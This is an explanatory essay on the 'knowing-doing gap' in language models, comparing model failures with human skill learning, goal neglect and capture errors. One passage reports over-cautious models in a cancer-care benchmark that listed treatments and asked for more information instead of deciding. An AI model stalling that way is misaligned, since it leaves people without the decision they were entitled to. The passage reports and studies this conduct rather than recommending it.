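# Limits of the human knowing-doing analogy for language models

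## The analogy and the failures it is meant to explain

A language model, a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, can state a rule correctly and then write something that breaks it. For example, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, one of which said that "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". When they then addressed the model as Pangolin and asked it questions in English, it failed to reply in German. Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain this failure. In further runs with hundreds of rewordings of each description, even the smallest models could recall what the chatbots were supposed to do, but they still found recalling it easier than doing it.

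Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between how often a model states the right rule or answer and how often it acts on it. One common explanation, borrowed from the psychology of skill, is that the model is like a novice who has read the rule but not yet practised it, and that practice would close the gap. This explanation is attractive partly because everyone has been a novice at something. Its implications depend on what training does to a model and on where a rule can be located when a model "has" it.

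### Training, weights and context

A model starts out as a large network of numbers with random values. These numbers are its weights, and there may be anywhere from millions to more than a trillion of them. In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, a program feeds the network text from the web, books and other sources. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program compares this guess with the token that really came next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the real one would have been more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the goal as making this sum as large as possible:

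Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network takes as input, and Θ stands for all the weights. The sum runs over the whole body of text, often trillions of tokens.

A model can say that a haiku has seventeen syllables because many texts have pushed its weights towards that continuation, not because anyone wrote the rule into the network. The formula treats a sentence that describes a behaviour like any other sentence, as something to predict. Training on the words "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" makes those words more probable, but it makes German answers more probable only if the network generalises from the description to the behaviour described.

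Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts or tasks. The texts are often demonstrations, such as a question paired with the sort of answer the developers want. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Both methods change the model's weights.

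The context is the text a model processes while it answers, including the user's question, any instructions and whatever the model has written so far. Processing this text does not change the model's weights. When a chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation, the software around it has usually supplied the earlier text again.

A rule can therefore affect a model's answer from the weights or from the context, and the model can copy a rule from its weights into the context by writing it down. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Berglund and colleagues did not allow this in their test, so their model could not first write "I am Pangolin, so I should use German" and then read it back. It had to begin the German reply in a single pass, which is one run of the network from input to next token.

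Philosophy and psychology also distinguish declarative knowledge, which can be stated, such as a fact or a rule, from procedural knowledge, which people show by doing something, whether or not they can state it. For example, most native speakers of English put adjectives in the usual order but could not say what the order is. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this distinction famous as "knowing that" and "knowing how". *Evaluating and Understanding Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, applies these terms to what models can recall and what tasks they can perform.

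With language models, it is safer to start by treating "knowing" and "doing" as names for two kinds of test. The first measures whether a model can state a rule, and the second whether it can apply the rule to a case. A difference between the two scores is a fact about the model's behaviour, and does not by itself show that the model has two kinds of knowledge, let alone two separate stores of it.

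### Three failures under one name

In the Pangolin case, the rule is in the weights, if it is anywhere, and the context contains no trace of German. To succeed, the model would need out-of-context reasoning, which means using information learned in training that does not appear in the context. A harder version of the test omits the chatbot's name and mentions only the company that makes it, so the model has to combine two facts from separate documents. Berglund and colleagues describe this ability as generalising from declarative information to procedural knowledge, so the psychologists' vocabulary was in use early on. But a model could fail this test simply because nothing in the question prompts it to recall the rule.

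Failure to retrieve a rule from the weights cannot explain a model's error when the model has just written the rule out. Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave the model Gemma2 27B a gambling problem in which it chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A standard method, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), scores each option by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the option has been tried, then picks the option with the highest score. The researchers had the model write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The written reasoning was correct 89% of the time, yet the model often chose the best of the options it had already tried, even though the scores were only a few lines above. Van Duijn and colleagues reserve the term knowing-doing gap for roughly this situation, in which a model produces a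 correct algorithm but does not execute it correctly.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an even simpler example, in which the model gpt-oss-20b moves through a small grid with walls. In three of the failures the paper illustrates, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved in that direction anyway. Three selected examples don't show how common this is, but they are hard to explain by ignorance of the wall.

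The remaining failure concerns definitions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme, producing a line that does not rhyme, and then recognising that it does not. The model has to apply a general rule to a particular instance, and the difficulty may lie in judging or constructing the instance. Law and medicine often require this kind of application. *KLEAR* (2026), a test of Korean language models, distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. In the first, the model recalls a false fact or never engages the required rule. In the second, it invokes the right rule but misapplies it, for example by misjudging a condition or an exception. Misapplied knowledge accounted for 21.1% of the wrong answers to questions that could be answered by recall alone, and for 36.6% to 44.0% of those to questions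 that required application. The two groups of questions also differed in subject matter, so the comparison is rough.

The name has since spread further. *MIRROR* (2026) uses it for models that can report which subjects they are weak in but do not act on that information. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) applies it to models that do not call an outside tool, where the "knowing" is internal activity indicating that the task needs one rather than a statement by the model.

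Some apparent gaps between knowing and doing have other causes. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that has a user's pollen allergy on record but recommends a spring picnic in an open field. The memory software may not have retrieved the record, the model may have failed to extract the allergy from a long passage, or the allergy may have been stated plainly and the model ignored it. The study classified 722 cases in which one such system passed the knowledge test but failed the matching action test, and the most common fault was failing to extract the preference from the passage. For agents that run simulated businesses, *STOCKTAKE* (2026) similarly distinguishes misreading the situation from reading it correctly but acting badly, and notes that the two need different fixes. Practice, likewise, could help a model that misjudges instances but do little for one that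 never retrieves the rule.

### The failure in models from 2026

Several of these examples involve models that were old by the end of 2026, and newer models might not have the same problem. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care. Eight of the models were released between February and April 2026. The researchers derived 1,586 of the decisions from American treatment guidelines and took the other 419 from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer. The models had to give a decision and their reasoning for each item, and a conventional program that used no language model compared the output with a reference answer.

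The researchers then counted the items in which the reasoning contained the right next step but the final decision did not reflect it. The share ranged from 3.1% of items for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. The failure persists, but it is far from the main source of error. Qwen 3.6-Plus gave a fully correct answer on only about 32% of the guideline items, so this failure accounts for roughly one in eight of its misses.

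Over-caution explains part of even that gap, which was largest in the models that were most reluctant to commit themselves. Typically, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed them, including the right one, but then asked for more information instead of choosing. In other cases, it named the biomarker that should have determined the choice but still presented several treatments as options. A small gap does not necessarily reflect skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a small gap because it committed itself more readily, but it was often wrong. On about 21% of the guideline items, it acted when it should have stopped or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven cautious models.

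The word "knowing" is also a problem. The scoring program matches text, so a model that merely lists the right step among others gets credit for knowing it. A student who writes down all three options on an exam has not shown that they know which one is right. Zhang and colleagues call these cases failures of decision and not of knowledge, but a text match cannot establish that. It is safer to say that models of early 2026 still sometimes wrote down the right step and decided otherwise, and that the published percentages are a rough upper limit on how often they did so after singling out the right step.

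### The analogy as an argument

In *Think with Skills*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) note that a medical student may memorise symptoms and descriptions of surgical procedures and still need extensive clinical training before becoming a physician. They suggest that a model given written expert guidance is in a similar position, and they train theirs on worked plans and then on attempts that a program checks. The comparison draws on the psychologist John Anderson's theory ACT-R, which separates stored facts from production rules, which are if-then units of skill. As *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) summarises the theory, enough practice stores these rules in procedural memory, where the right cue can trigger them. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that people can also describe long division and still slip when they divide 12345 by 42.

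Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can often state a rule before they can use it reliably.
2. In people, practice closes that gap by turning the stated rule into a skill.
3. A model that states a rule and does not act on it is in the novice's position: it has the declarative knowledge and lacks the procedural.
4. Training on demonstrations, or on attempts with feedback, does for a model what practice does for a person.
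5. So such training should close the model's gap.

In this form the argument requires only that models follow the same pattern of learning, not that they have minds or resemble brains in any detail. That makes it harder to dismiss than the loose talk of novices might suggest. Its conclusion could also be true even if the analogy is wrong. A model fine-tuned on enough German answers under the name Pangolin will very likely answer in German under that name, even if it never read the sentence about Pangolin, so the success of such training is weak support for the analogy. Better support would be evidence that learning the rule first helps, for instance by shortening the practice or by extending the behaviour to cases that the examples left out.

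The claims about people also need checking. Mancoridis and colleagues build their test on the assumption that a person who can correctly define a concept can also use it. This is hard to reconcile with the analogy, which assumes that people routinely state rules they cannot yet apply. Perhaps both assumptions are right about different rules, since someone who can define a haiku is much closer to writing one than someone who can describe an operation is to performing it. Experiments on human skill can show how far the first two premises hold, and whether people who break a rule they can repeat usually do so because they lack practice.

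A fairly direct test of whether the model is in the novice's position is to put the missing rule into the context, or let the model write it down before acting, and see whether the model then applies it. If it does so at once, with no change to its weights, the model lacked access to the rule rather than practice in using it.

Whether training amounts to practice is harder to determine, because researchers use the terms borrowed from human learning for different procedures. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tests whether models can "truly proceduralize routines" by giving a model a rule with one to three examples, then fifteen misleading turns of conversation, then a new case that it must get right on the first attempt. This measures whether the model can retain a rule within a context despite distraction. Fine-tuning leaves a lasting change in the weights, which is closer to what the human premise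 describes. The most directly relevant experiments vary what the model trains on (descriptions, demonstrations, scored attempts) and in what order, then compare what the model can state with what it does.

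## How people turn a stated rule into a skill

The argument's second premise requires that practice turn a stated rule into a skill. John Anderson gave the most detailed account of how this might happen. He built it as a computer simulation, so he had to specify what happens between reading a rule and using it without thinking.

Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, built on the psychologist Paul Fitts's description of how people learn a skill. At first, learners perform crudely and often talk themselves through the task. Then they eliminate their errors and stop talking. Eventually they do the task with little thought, and they may keep improving indefinitely. Fitts didn't explain why learning follows these stages. Anderson proposed that they reflect a change in the form of the knowledge, from facts to if-then production rules.

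### What a novice does with a fact

On this account, someone who has just read how to solve a kind of problem has learned only facts about it. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation* (2003), call these facts inert because they do nothing until one production rule retrieves them from memory and another uses them. Beginners do this with general rules, such as those for following instructions, searching a list or copying the pattern of a worked example. Anderson compares these rules to a computer interpreter, a program that reads another program as data and carries it out. In the interpretive step, the person retrieves the stated rule and works out what it requires in the current situation.

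Anderson thought it sensible for learning to start this way. A production rule controls behaviour directly, so a bad one can do a lot of damage, whereas people can notice that a fact is false and ignore it. His example is a gullible child who hears "If you want something then you can assume it has happened." A child who learned this directly as a production rule would never try to get anything, but one who stored it as a fact would soon find that it conflicts with experience and dismiss it as a lie.

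The same paper describes a student who had just read the side-angle-side postulate, which says that two triangles are congruent (the same in shape and size) if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that used it, the student paused repeatedly, went back to the wording ("check it one more time") and matched the sides and the angle to the diagram piece by piece. After four more problems, two of which used the same postulate, the student saw that it applied "right off the top of my head". The student had stopped reciting the postulate and seemed to recognise the whole pattern in one step. This example illustrates the theory but is only a weak test of it, because it covers one student and a handful of problems.

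Interpretation is flexible, but it is slow and puts a heavy load on memory. *Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985) describes more than a hundred students in introductory LISP programming classes, who got over 30% of their answers wrong. The students did not keep making the same mistake, as they would have if they had misunderstood a rule, and making one part of a problem more complex led to more errors in another part. Anderson concluded that they were mostly losing track of information as they worked. So even in this theory, people can break a rule they know for reasons other than lack of practice. Goal neglect, in which people fail to follow a task rule that they understood and can still repeat, may be another such case.

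### How the fact becomes a production rule

Anderson called the process that removes the interpretive step knowledge compilation. In ACT\*, the predecessor of ACT-R, it had two parts. Proceduralization builds a retrieved fact into a production rule, so that the person need not retrieve it again. Composition merges production rules that fire one after the other. If "if A, then B" fires and then "if C, then D", the merged rule is

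IF A and (C − B), THEN B and D

where C − B stands for whatever D's rule requires that B has not already supplied.

Learning to dial a telephone number involves both composition and proceduralization. A beginner has one rule for dialling the first digit and another for dialling the next, and has to keep the number in mind throughout. Composition combines these into a single rule that dials both digits. Proceduralization writes the digits of a particular number into the rule. After enough of both, one rule remains: if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815. Anderson remarks that he knew certain numbers as something to dial rather than as a fact.

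Taatgen and Lee work through a richer example from a simplified air traffic control game. Players move planes between three holding levels and land them on suitable runways before the fuel runs out. A new player has two relevant instructions in memory:

- To land a plane, look at Hold Level 1.
- Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen.

The player also brings three general production rules, which would serve in any task:

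- Fetch the instruction: if you have to do a task, retrieve the next instruction for it.
- Find the place: if the instruction is to look at something, retrieve its location.
- Move the eyes: if you have retrieved a location, look there.

The first time, the player recalls the instruction "look at Hold Level 1", then recalls that Hold Level 1 is at the "bottom left", and then looks there. This is slow because it takes two retrievals, and memory supplies one fact at a time.

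Compilation then merges retrieving the instruction and finding the place into one rule, "If you have to land a plane, retrieve the location of Hold Level 1." The instruction is now part of the rule, so the player no longer has to retrieve it. When the player uses this rule and then looks at the location, compilation can merge those two steps as well, giving "If you have to land a plane, look at the bottom left of the screen." This rule needs no retrieval. It also does not mention Hold Level 1, so a player who had only this rule could not explain why to look there. If the designers moved Hold Level 1 to the top right, the player would presumably keep looking at the bottom left for a while.

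Compiled rules can also be wrong. Suppose a player remembers successfully landing a DC-10 on the short runway and does it again. Compilation can turn this into a rule to land DC-10s on the short runway, although the game allows this only in some weather and runway conditions. Taatgen and Lee blame this kind of error on the strategy of copying past successes, not on compilation itself.

### Why Anderson replaced the original mechanism

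The air traffic example relies on a later mechanism, production compilation. Anderson had abandoned the original mechanism by 1998 because, according to Taatgen and Lee, it lacked empirical support and had too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, some of which sent the simulation into endless loops or made it stop too early.

Doubts about two companion mechanisms had arisen even sooner. One generalised from examples, so that a child who had learned "kicks" and "hugs" would form a rule for adding -s to any verb. The other narrowed a rule that was too broad, for instance by restricting the -s to singular subjects. In his 1985 paper, Anderson admitted to a "notable lack of success" in testing them, although he was still satisfied with the evidence for compilation.

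ACT-R's next mechanism had a different problem. A model had to set itself the goal of building the materials for a new rule, and *Proceduralization in ACT-R* objects that this would give people deliberate control over which production rules they acquire. In *Skill Acquisition*, Taatgen describes developing a replacement in 1999, production compilation, which forms new rules as a by-product of doing the task.

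The main safeguard in production compilation is that no rule may make more than one retrieval from declarative memory. For example, a person can add three numbers by retrieving the sum of the first two, then retrieving the sum of that result and the third. Both ACT\* and its rival Soar could merge these steps into one rule that adds any three numbers, which people generally cannot do even after long practice. Production compilation can merge all the steps only for specific numbers. Someone who often adds 1, 2 and 3 may acquire a rule that answers 6 immediately, but that rule does not apply to 9, 3 and 4. Every compiled rule is therefore narrower than the rules it came from.

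Taatgen and Lee's model learned the air traffic game about as well as people did, but they had to choose how to represent the instructions in the model's memory, and they acknowledge that other interpretations were possible. This match with human performance therefore supports the model as a whole more than it supports this one mechanism.

### How a new rule displaces the old ones

A newly compiled rule has to compete with the rules that produced it. In ACT-R each production rule has a utility, a number that reflects how well things have gone when the rule fired. If several rules fit the situation, the one with the highest utility usually wins, though random noise sometimes lets another through. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates the utility of the rules that led up to it:

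U(n) = U(n−1) + a[R(n) − U(n−1)]

Here U(n−1) is the old utility, U(n) is the new one, R(n) is the target and a is the learning rate. Each update moves the utility a fixed fraction of the way to the target. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of online notes on ACT-R, gives 0.2 as the default rate. The target is normally the reward minus the time between the rule's selection and the reward, so rules that fired earlier get less credit.

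In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) explains that a new rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time compilation produces the same rule again. Suppose the utility starts at 0, the learning rate a is 0.2 and the target stays at 10. The utility is then 2 after one repetition, 3.6 after two, 6.7 after five and 8.9 after ten, with each repetition adding less than the one before.

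A new rule that has never fired has not received a reward, so the standard ACT-R software sets its target to the current utility of its parent, the earlier of the two rules it merges. In the example, the parent has a utility of 10, and the new rule's utility approaches 10 without exceeding it. Once the two utilities are close, noise will sometimes lead ACT-R to select the new rule, which then starts to receive its own rewards. Because the new rule skips a step, it fires closer to the reward and gets a higher target. If the reward is 12 and the parent fires two seconds before it arrives, the parent's target is 10. If the new rule fires only one second before, its target is 11, so its utility will eventually exceed the parent's.

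These numbers are not measurements of people. *Introduction to ACT R*, an online guide, states that there is no strong theory or evidence for any particular learning rule here, and earlier versions of ACT-R used a different one. Some of Anderson's data from LISP learners also suggest a quicker process. Between the first and second functions they wrote, their median number of errors in the basic syntax fell from two to zero, and the median time to enter it fell from 237 to 96 seconds. These drops fit the 1985 theory well, in which a compiled rule was ready for the next problem. A utility that climbs slowly from zero would not explain them well unless the learners were just copying the function they had just written.

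### Rival accounts: chunking and remembered instances

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed another theory of skill in 1981. They called the mechanism chunking, and it became part of Soar, a simulation of the mind that researchers also use to build AI agents. Soar learns when no action fits the situation or when it cannot choose between several that do. It sets up a subproblem, reasons its way to an answer, and stores a new rule that summarises the reasoning. It applies that rule the next time it meets a similar obstacle. The reasoning may draw on a stated rule, but it does not have to.

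Soar can use a rule after learning it once, which is convenient for an AI agent but probably too fast for a person. Laird reports that when he and his colleagues tried to model human learning closely, they had to change Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it. Chunking has also produced rules that were too general and rules so large that checking whether they applied took too much computation.

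Gordon Logan's instance theory is a more radical alternative, in which practice creates no new rules. According to *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997), the theory holds that people begin with a general procedure and also remember the particular problems they have solved. When a problem comes up again, they can recall the answer instead of computing it. A child who at first counts out 7 + 5 and later just remembers 12 has become skilled in this sense. Logan showed that if the fastest memory to be retrieved supplies the answer, performance would follow the usual practice curve, on which each further gain takes longer.

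Reversing a practised task helps show whether people are using remembered instances or production rules. A production rule runs only from its condition to its action. For example, the LISP function CAR returns the first item of a list. That fact is equally useful for working out what a program does and for writing one, but the two tasks need different production rules. A remembered instance works in both directions, so someone who remembers that three letters on from D is G can also go back from G to D. Rabinowitz and Goldberg found that people who had practised only a few such problems were also quick at the reversed versions.

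With LISP, by contrast, practice hardly carried over to the reverse task. McKendree and Anderson had people spend four days working out the results of LISP expressions. Their average time fell from 18.2 to 10.0 seconds and accuracy rose from 58% to 85%. Accuracy at writing expressions that would produce a given result rose only from 71% to 74%. The researchers did not time the writing task, though, so they would have missed any gain in speed.

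### The sports-schedule experiments

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass ran three experiments to look for rules and instances at the same time. Participants, most of them students, memorised eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. They learned only afterwards that each fact was an example of a rule for its sport. The second skydiving session, for instance, was always two days after the first and one hour earlier in the day. Over four or five days, they answered hundreds of questions that gave one session and asked for the other. For most sports, they practised only one direction until the researchers introduced the reverse on a later day.

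If practice creates production rules, people should gradually become better in the practised direction than in the reverse, and they did in both experiments. On the last day of the first experiment, participants took 0.39 seconds longer in the reverse direction for sports that the researchers had reversed on the third or fourth day. The reverse direction took no extra time for sports reversed earlier. In the second experiment, which gave participants more practice, the gap was 0.60 seconds and emerged around the third day, after about 64 trials.

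But even 0.60 seconds is less than a tenth of the time an answer took, so participants were far from starting again when the direction changed. They may have fallen back on the rule as a stated fact, which can be used in either direction. Anderson and colleagues point out that using the fact requires an extra retrieval from memory, which would explain the small delay.

Participants also seemed to draw on remembered instances. In the second experiment, a quarter of the questions for each sport repeated the same dates, and participants answered these slightly faster than the others, in 7.74 seconds rather than 8.01. In the third experiment, half the questions were repeats for one group, and the difference grew to about two seconds.

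Of the other two groups in that experiment, one practised only on repeated questions and the other only on new ones. When everyone then had to answer new questions, the repeated-question group took 11.2 seconds on average and made 10.1% errors, while the new-question group took 9.6 seconds and made 4.0% errors. The repeated-question group was reliably slower than the other two groups combined, but its errors varied too much between people for the difference in errors to be conclusive. Still, the results suggest that repeating a few cases is a poor way to learn a general rule.

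The researchers concluded that people had answered in four ways, listed here from least to most efficient:

1. They recalled the original example and worked out the answer by analogy.
2. They recalled a general rule that they had put into words, and interpreted it.
3. They used a production rule that applied directly to that sport.
4. They remembered the answer to the same question.

Anderson and colleagues describe these as stages, but stress that they overlap and that a person may use several on the same day. They also judge it implausible that any single learning mechanism could account for skill, which complicates the premise that practice turns a stated rule into a skill. Practice probably created production rules in these experiments, but some of the improvement came from remembering answers. The participants also began with examples and worked out the rules from them, whereas the analogy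 with language models concerns a learner who begins with the rule.

Participants' reports about their own methods were of limited use. After each question, the researchers asked 15 participants whether they had used a rule or the original example. On the first day, before any difference between the directions had appeared, most answers were "rule", so these participants were probably thinking of a rule in words. One participant claimed to have used the example every time, and another claimed never to have used it. By the end of the second experiment, people had forgotten where some of their skill came from. They could not recall 37% of the original examples, yet they got only about 3% of the practice questions wrong.

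### Seven predictions

These theories lead to seven predictions about a person who has just learned a rule in words. All seven follow from ACT-R, but only some follow from competing theories.

1. People can apply a stated rule at once, though slowly, by interpreting it. They need only to retrieve the rule and to have general procedures for following it. Soar can also reason from an instruction, and Logan's learners start with a general procedure, so neither rival disagrees. A novice in all these theories is slow and makes mistakes but isn't helpless, which already fits poorly with a model that can recall that Pangolin answers in German and shows no sign of doing so.

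2. Using the rule builds the skill, and rereading it does not, with smaller gains as practice goes on. In ACT-R, rereading can make the fact easier to retrieve, but compilation happens only when production rules fire. Both rivals also tie learning to solving problems. In its standard form, however, Soar acquires each new rule in a single step.

3. The fact works in both directions, but the skill works mainly in the practised one. Soar's learned rules also run from conditions to actions, so it should predict much the same. Instance theory predicts no such asymmetry for remembered cases, since a stored question and answer can serve either way.

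4. Skill becomes specific to what people practised. In ACT-R, this means specific to the production rules involved, which may have little to do with surface appearance. Anderson describes people who moved between two text editors that had different commands but required nearly the same steps. They were almost as fast as people who had used the new editor all along, whereas moving to an editor that worked differently set them back considerably. Instance theory predicts something narrower, an advantage only for the particular problems that people have already solved. Chunking can produce more general rules than either.

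5. Outcomes decide which of several competing production rules wins. Soar also adjusts utilities according to reward, although it can use explicit preferences between actions as well. In Logan's theory speed settles the matter: a person gives whichever answer comes to mind first, whether or not it was well rewarded in the past.

6. Learning the rule first helps later practice. The rule lets people make correct attempts early on, which gives compilation something useful to work with. The wording probably matters, too. Pirolli and Anderson found that students wrote four short LISP programs in 57 minutes after reading how to construct such programs, against 85 minutes after reading how the programs work. But ACT-R also allows people to start from a worked example, so it does not predict that a stated rule is always the better start. For Logan, the rule would help only by supplying a procedure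 until memory takes over.

7. People cannot read off a practised skill and report it. They may still remember the fact they started from, but the production rule itself is not open to inspection. Soar also keeps its rules apart from the facts it can retrieve, which points the same way. If the skill consists of remembered instances, on the other hand, people should be able to recall at least some of them.

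## People who remember a rule and do not follow it

Anderson's novices, like the geometry student, struggle with a new rule but try to use it. His theory gives no reason to expect a student who recites a postulate perfectly and then works as though it did not exist. Even in people, then, lack of practice is a poor explanation for reciting a rule and ignoring it.

People sometimes remember a rule and do not follow it, and psychologists have studied this separately from skill. They mostly explain it as a result of competition, either among the requirements of a complicated task or between the intended action and a more familiar one.

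### Goal neglect

John Duncan and his colleagues described goal neglect in 1996, defining it as "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered" (quoted in Cullen, Brennan and colleagues, 2016, *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*).

Duncan's original test was a letter-monitoring task. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* (Arabacı, Cakir and Parris, 2024) used it in much the same form. The screen first shows "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT". Pairs of letters or digits then flash up on either side of a central dot, a new pair every 0.4 seconds. The participant reads aloud the letters on the instructed side and ignores the digits. After ten pairs, a plus or minus sign appears in the middle, followed by three more pairs. A plus means the participant should watch the right side for those last three pairs,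 and a minus means the left.

On half the trials, the sign points to the side that the participant is already watching, so someone who ignores it still gets those trials right. Only the other half test whether the participant follows the sign. Some of Duncan's participants kept reading from the same side, although they could explain the sign before and after the task. Arabacı and colleagues stuck paper labels reading "PLUS" and "MINUS" to the correct sides of the monitor, so forgetting what the signs meant is an even less likely explanation in their version.

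This kind of neglect is common in patients with frontal lobe damage. Among healthy people, it is most common in those who score low on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016) found in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* that young adults who reported more inattention in daily life also did worse on a test of goal neglect.

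Failing to follow a remembered rule is not rare. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. Participants had to state correctly how to respond in every situation before they could start. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a participant got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, which happened in 28% of cases. In 65% of those cases, the participant could still state the rule correctly at the end. Scores on the tasks correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.57, and the correlation stayed the same when the researchers left out the rules that people had misremembered.

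### Why extra instructions make it worse

Complicated tasks produce more neglect, and an experiment that Duncan and his colleagues published in 2008 makes it unlikely that this is simply because people are too busy to do everything at once. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes the experiment. Participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in either colour or form but not both, they had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise they had to do nothing. One group learned only these rules. The other group also learned to add up digits that had no shapes around them, but the experimenters told them that no such digits would appear in the main part of the experiment.

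Both groups then did the same task. The group with the extra, useless instruction was much more likely to neglect a rule, typically by pressing the key when the shapes matched in both respects. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, participants similarly missed more targets after learning four rules than after learning two, although only one rule applied at any moment.

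Duncan proposed that people turn instructions into a "task model", a working record of everything the task requires. This record has limited room, so its parts compete as it fills up, and a weakly represented rule may stop influencing behaviour even though the person can still recall it when asked.

Bhandari and Duncan then found that the total number of rules was not what mattered most. Each of their tasks mixed two unrelated sub-tasks. In one, for example, participants had to touch the lower-case letter under a picture of a motorbike, but if there was a dot below that letter, they had to touch the dot instead. This exception applied on a quarter of trials. The researchers could make a sub-task more complex by adding two earlier steps, in which a symbol showed participants which half of the screen to use and they then had to find the motorbike rather than the car.

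Adding these steps to a sub-task made people worse at handling that sub-task's exception, but adding them to the other sub-task made little difference. Across two experiments, participants handled exceptions correctly 82.8% of the time when the extra steps were in the same sub-task as the exception and 92.4% of the time when they were in the other one, even though the full set of instructions was equally long in both cases. The errors did not come from having too much to juggle while answering, since participants had up to 20 seconds to respond and did no better on simplified trials that left out the extra steps.

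These results suggest that people fail to follow a rule mainly because they have trouble setting aside related rules that compete with it. That might also explain the 2008 result, since the useless rule about adding digits concerned the same kind of display as the useful ones. The order in which people heard the rules did not seem to matter. Those who heard the rules of the two sub-tasks interleaved did about as well as those who heard all the rules for one sub-task before the other.

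The errors look like the result of competition. In 30 cases in the first experiment, a participant got at least half of a sub-task's exceptions wrong. Misremembering could explain only nine of these. In 11, the participant mostly treated every trial as an ordinary one, and in another eight, the participant mostly used a response from the other sub-task or an earlier task.

### When practice makes neglect permanent

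Goal neglect can get worse with practice, which is a problem for anyone who recommends practice as the cure. Bhandari and Duncan tracked the participants with the worst failures from trial to trial. At the start, these participants followed the correct rule about 40% of the time and the wrong rule they eventually settled on about as often. Over roughly the first ten trials, the correct response almost disappeared, the wrong one became nearly universal, and responses became much faster.

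The researchers selected these cases because they ended badly, so the selection explains part of the decline. The more informative finding is that the participants got a fair number right at first. They seem to have been undecided between two ways of doing the task and then settled on the wrong one. Bhandari and Duncan suggest that this may be an example of Anderson's knowledge compilation. If so, practice made the participants fluent, as the theory predicts, but in the wrong method.

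Neglect mostly appears in unfamiliar tasks, so the people who show it are novices, as the novice explanation holds, and correct practice might well protect them. But lack of practice at the neglected rule does not explain the difference between the two groups in the 2008 experiment. Both groups performed the same task, but one received an extra instruction.

Arabacı and colleagues also reduced neglect with magnetic stimulation. They gave 26 young adults 20 minutes of it over a region at the front of the brain that helps keep information in mind, and a sham version on another day. Allowing for age and fluid intelligence, they found less neglect after the real stimulation. The experiment was small, but the stimulation presumably reduced neglect without teaching anyone what the plus sign meant.

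### Capture errors

In a capture error, a familiar or more prominent action replaces the one a person intended. Roca, García and colleagues (2018), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, give the example of someone who turns on a computer to pay the bills, sees the browser icon and ends up answering emails. In a more serious case they mention, two police officers claimed to have shot a suspect when they had meant to use a taser. The person knows what to do and may have done it many times, but the competing action is stronger, often because of practice.

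A rival rule can also be a recent instruction rather than an old habit. Roca and colleagues describe a healthy 70-year-old lawyer who spent a minute listing words that began with "p" and then had to list animals. After eight animals in half a minute, she named one that began with "p" and went back to listing "p" words that were not animals. That answer satisfied both rules, which apparently revived the first one.

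The researchers tried to produce the same effect in 101 healthy people. Participants first repeated lists of digits in the order they heard them, then switched to repeating lists backwards. Some lists, such as 2-8-8-2, had the same answer either way. Two further tasks worked similarly with letters and numbers. People made more errors just after one of these ambiguous lists than on ordinary trials, although the difference was clear in only one of the three tasks. Their errors did not necessarily follow the old rule. Reviving a rule seems to interfere with performance more generally, and only sometimes makes people follow that rule outright.

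### Sorting cards by the old rule

The best-known case of knowing and not doing involves small children. *The development of executive function in early childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) uses a card-sorting task in which a child sees two target cards, such as a blue rabbit and a red boat. The child sorts red rabbits and blue boats first by colour and then by shape, so each card must go with one target in the first game and the other target in the second.

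Most three- to four-year-olds sort correctly in the first game and then keep using its rule in the second, even though the experimenter repeats the new rule on every trial and the children can answer questions like "Where do the flowers go in the shape game?" By age five, children typically switch without trouble.

Zelazo and colleagues found that children of this age could usually follow four rules at once, provided that no two rules required different responses to the same card, so the number of rules does not by itself explain the children's difficulty. They attribute the failure to conflict between rules, and argue that younger children cannot yet form a higher-order rule for choosing which pair to use ("if we are playing the shape game, then..."). Other psychologists attribute it to a weak memory for the new rule or an inability to suppress the old one.

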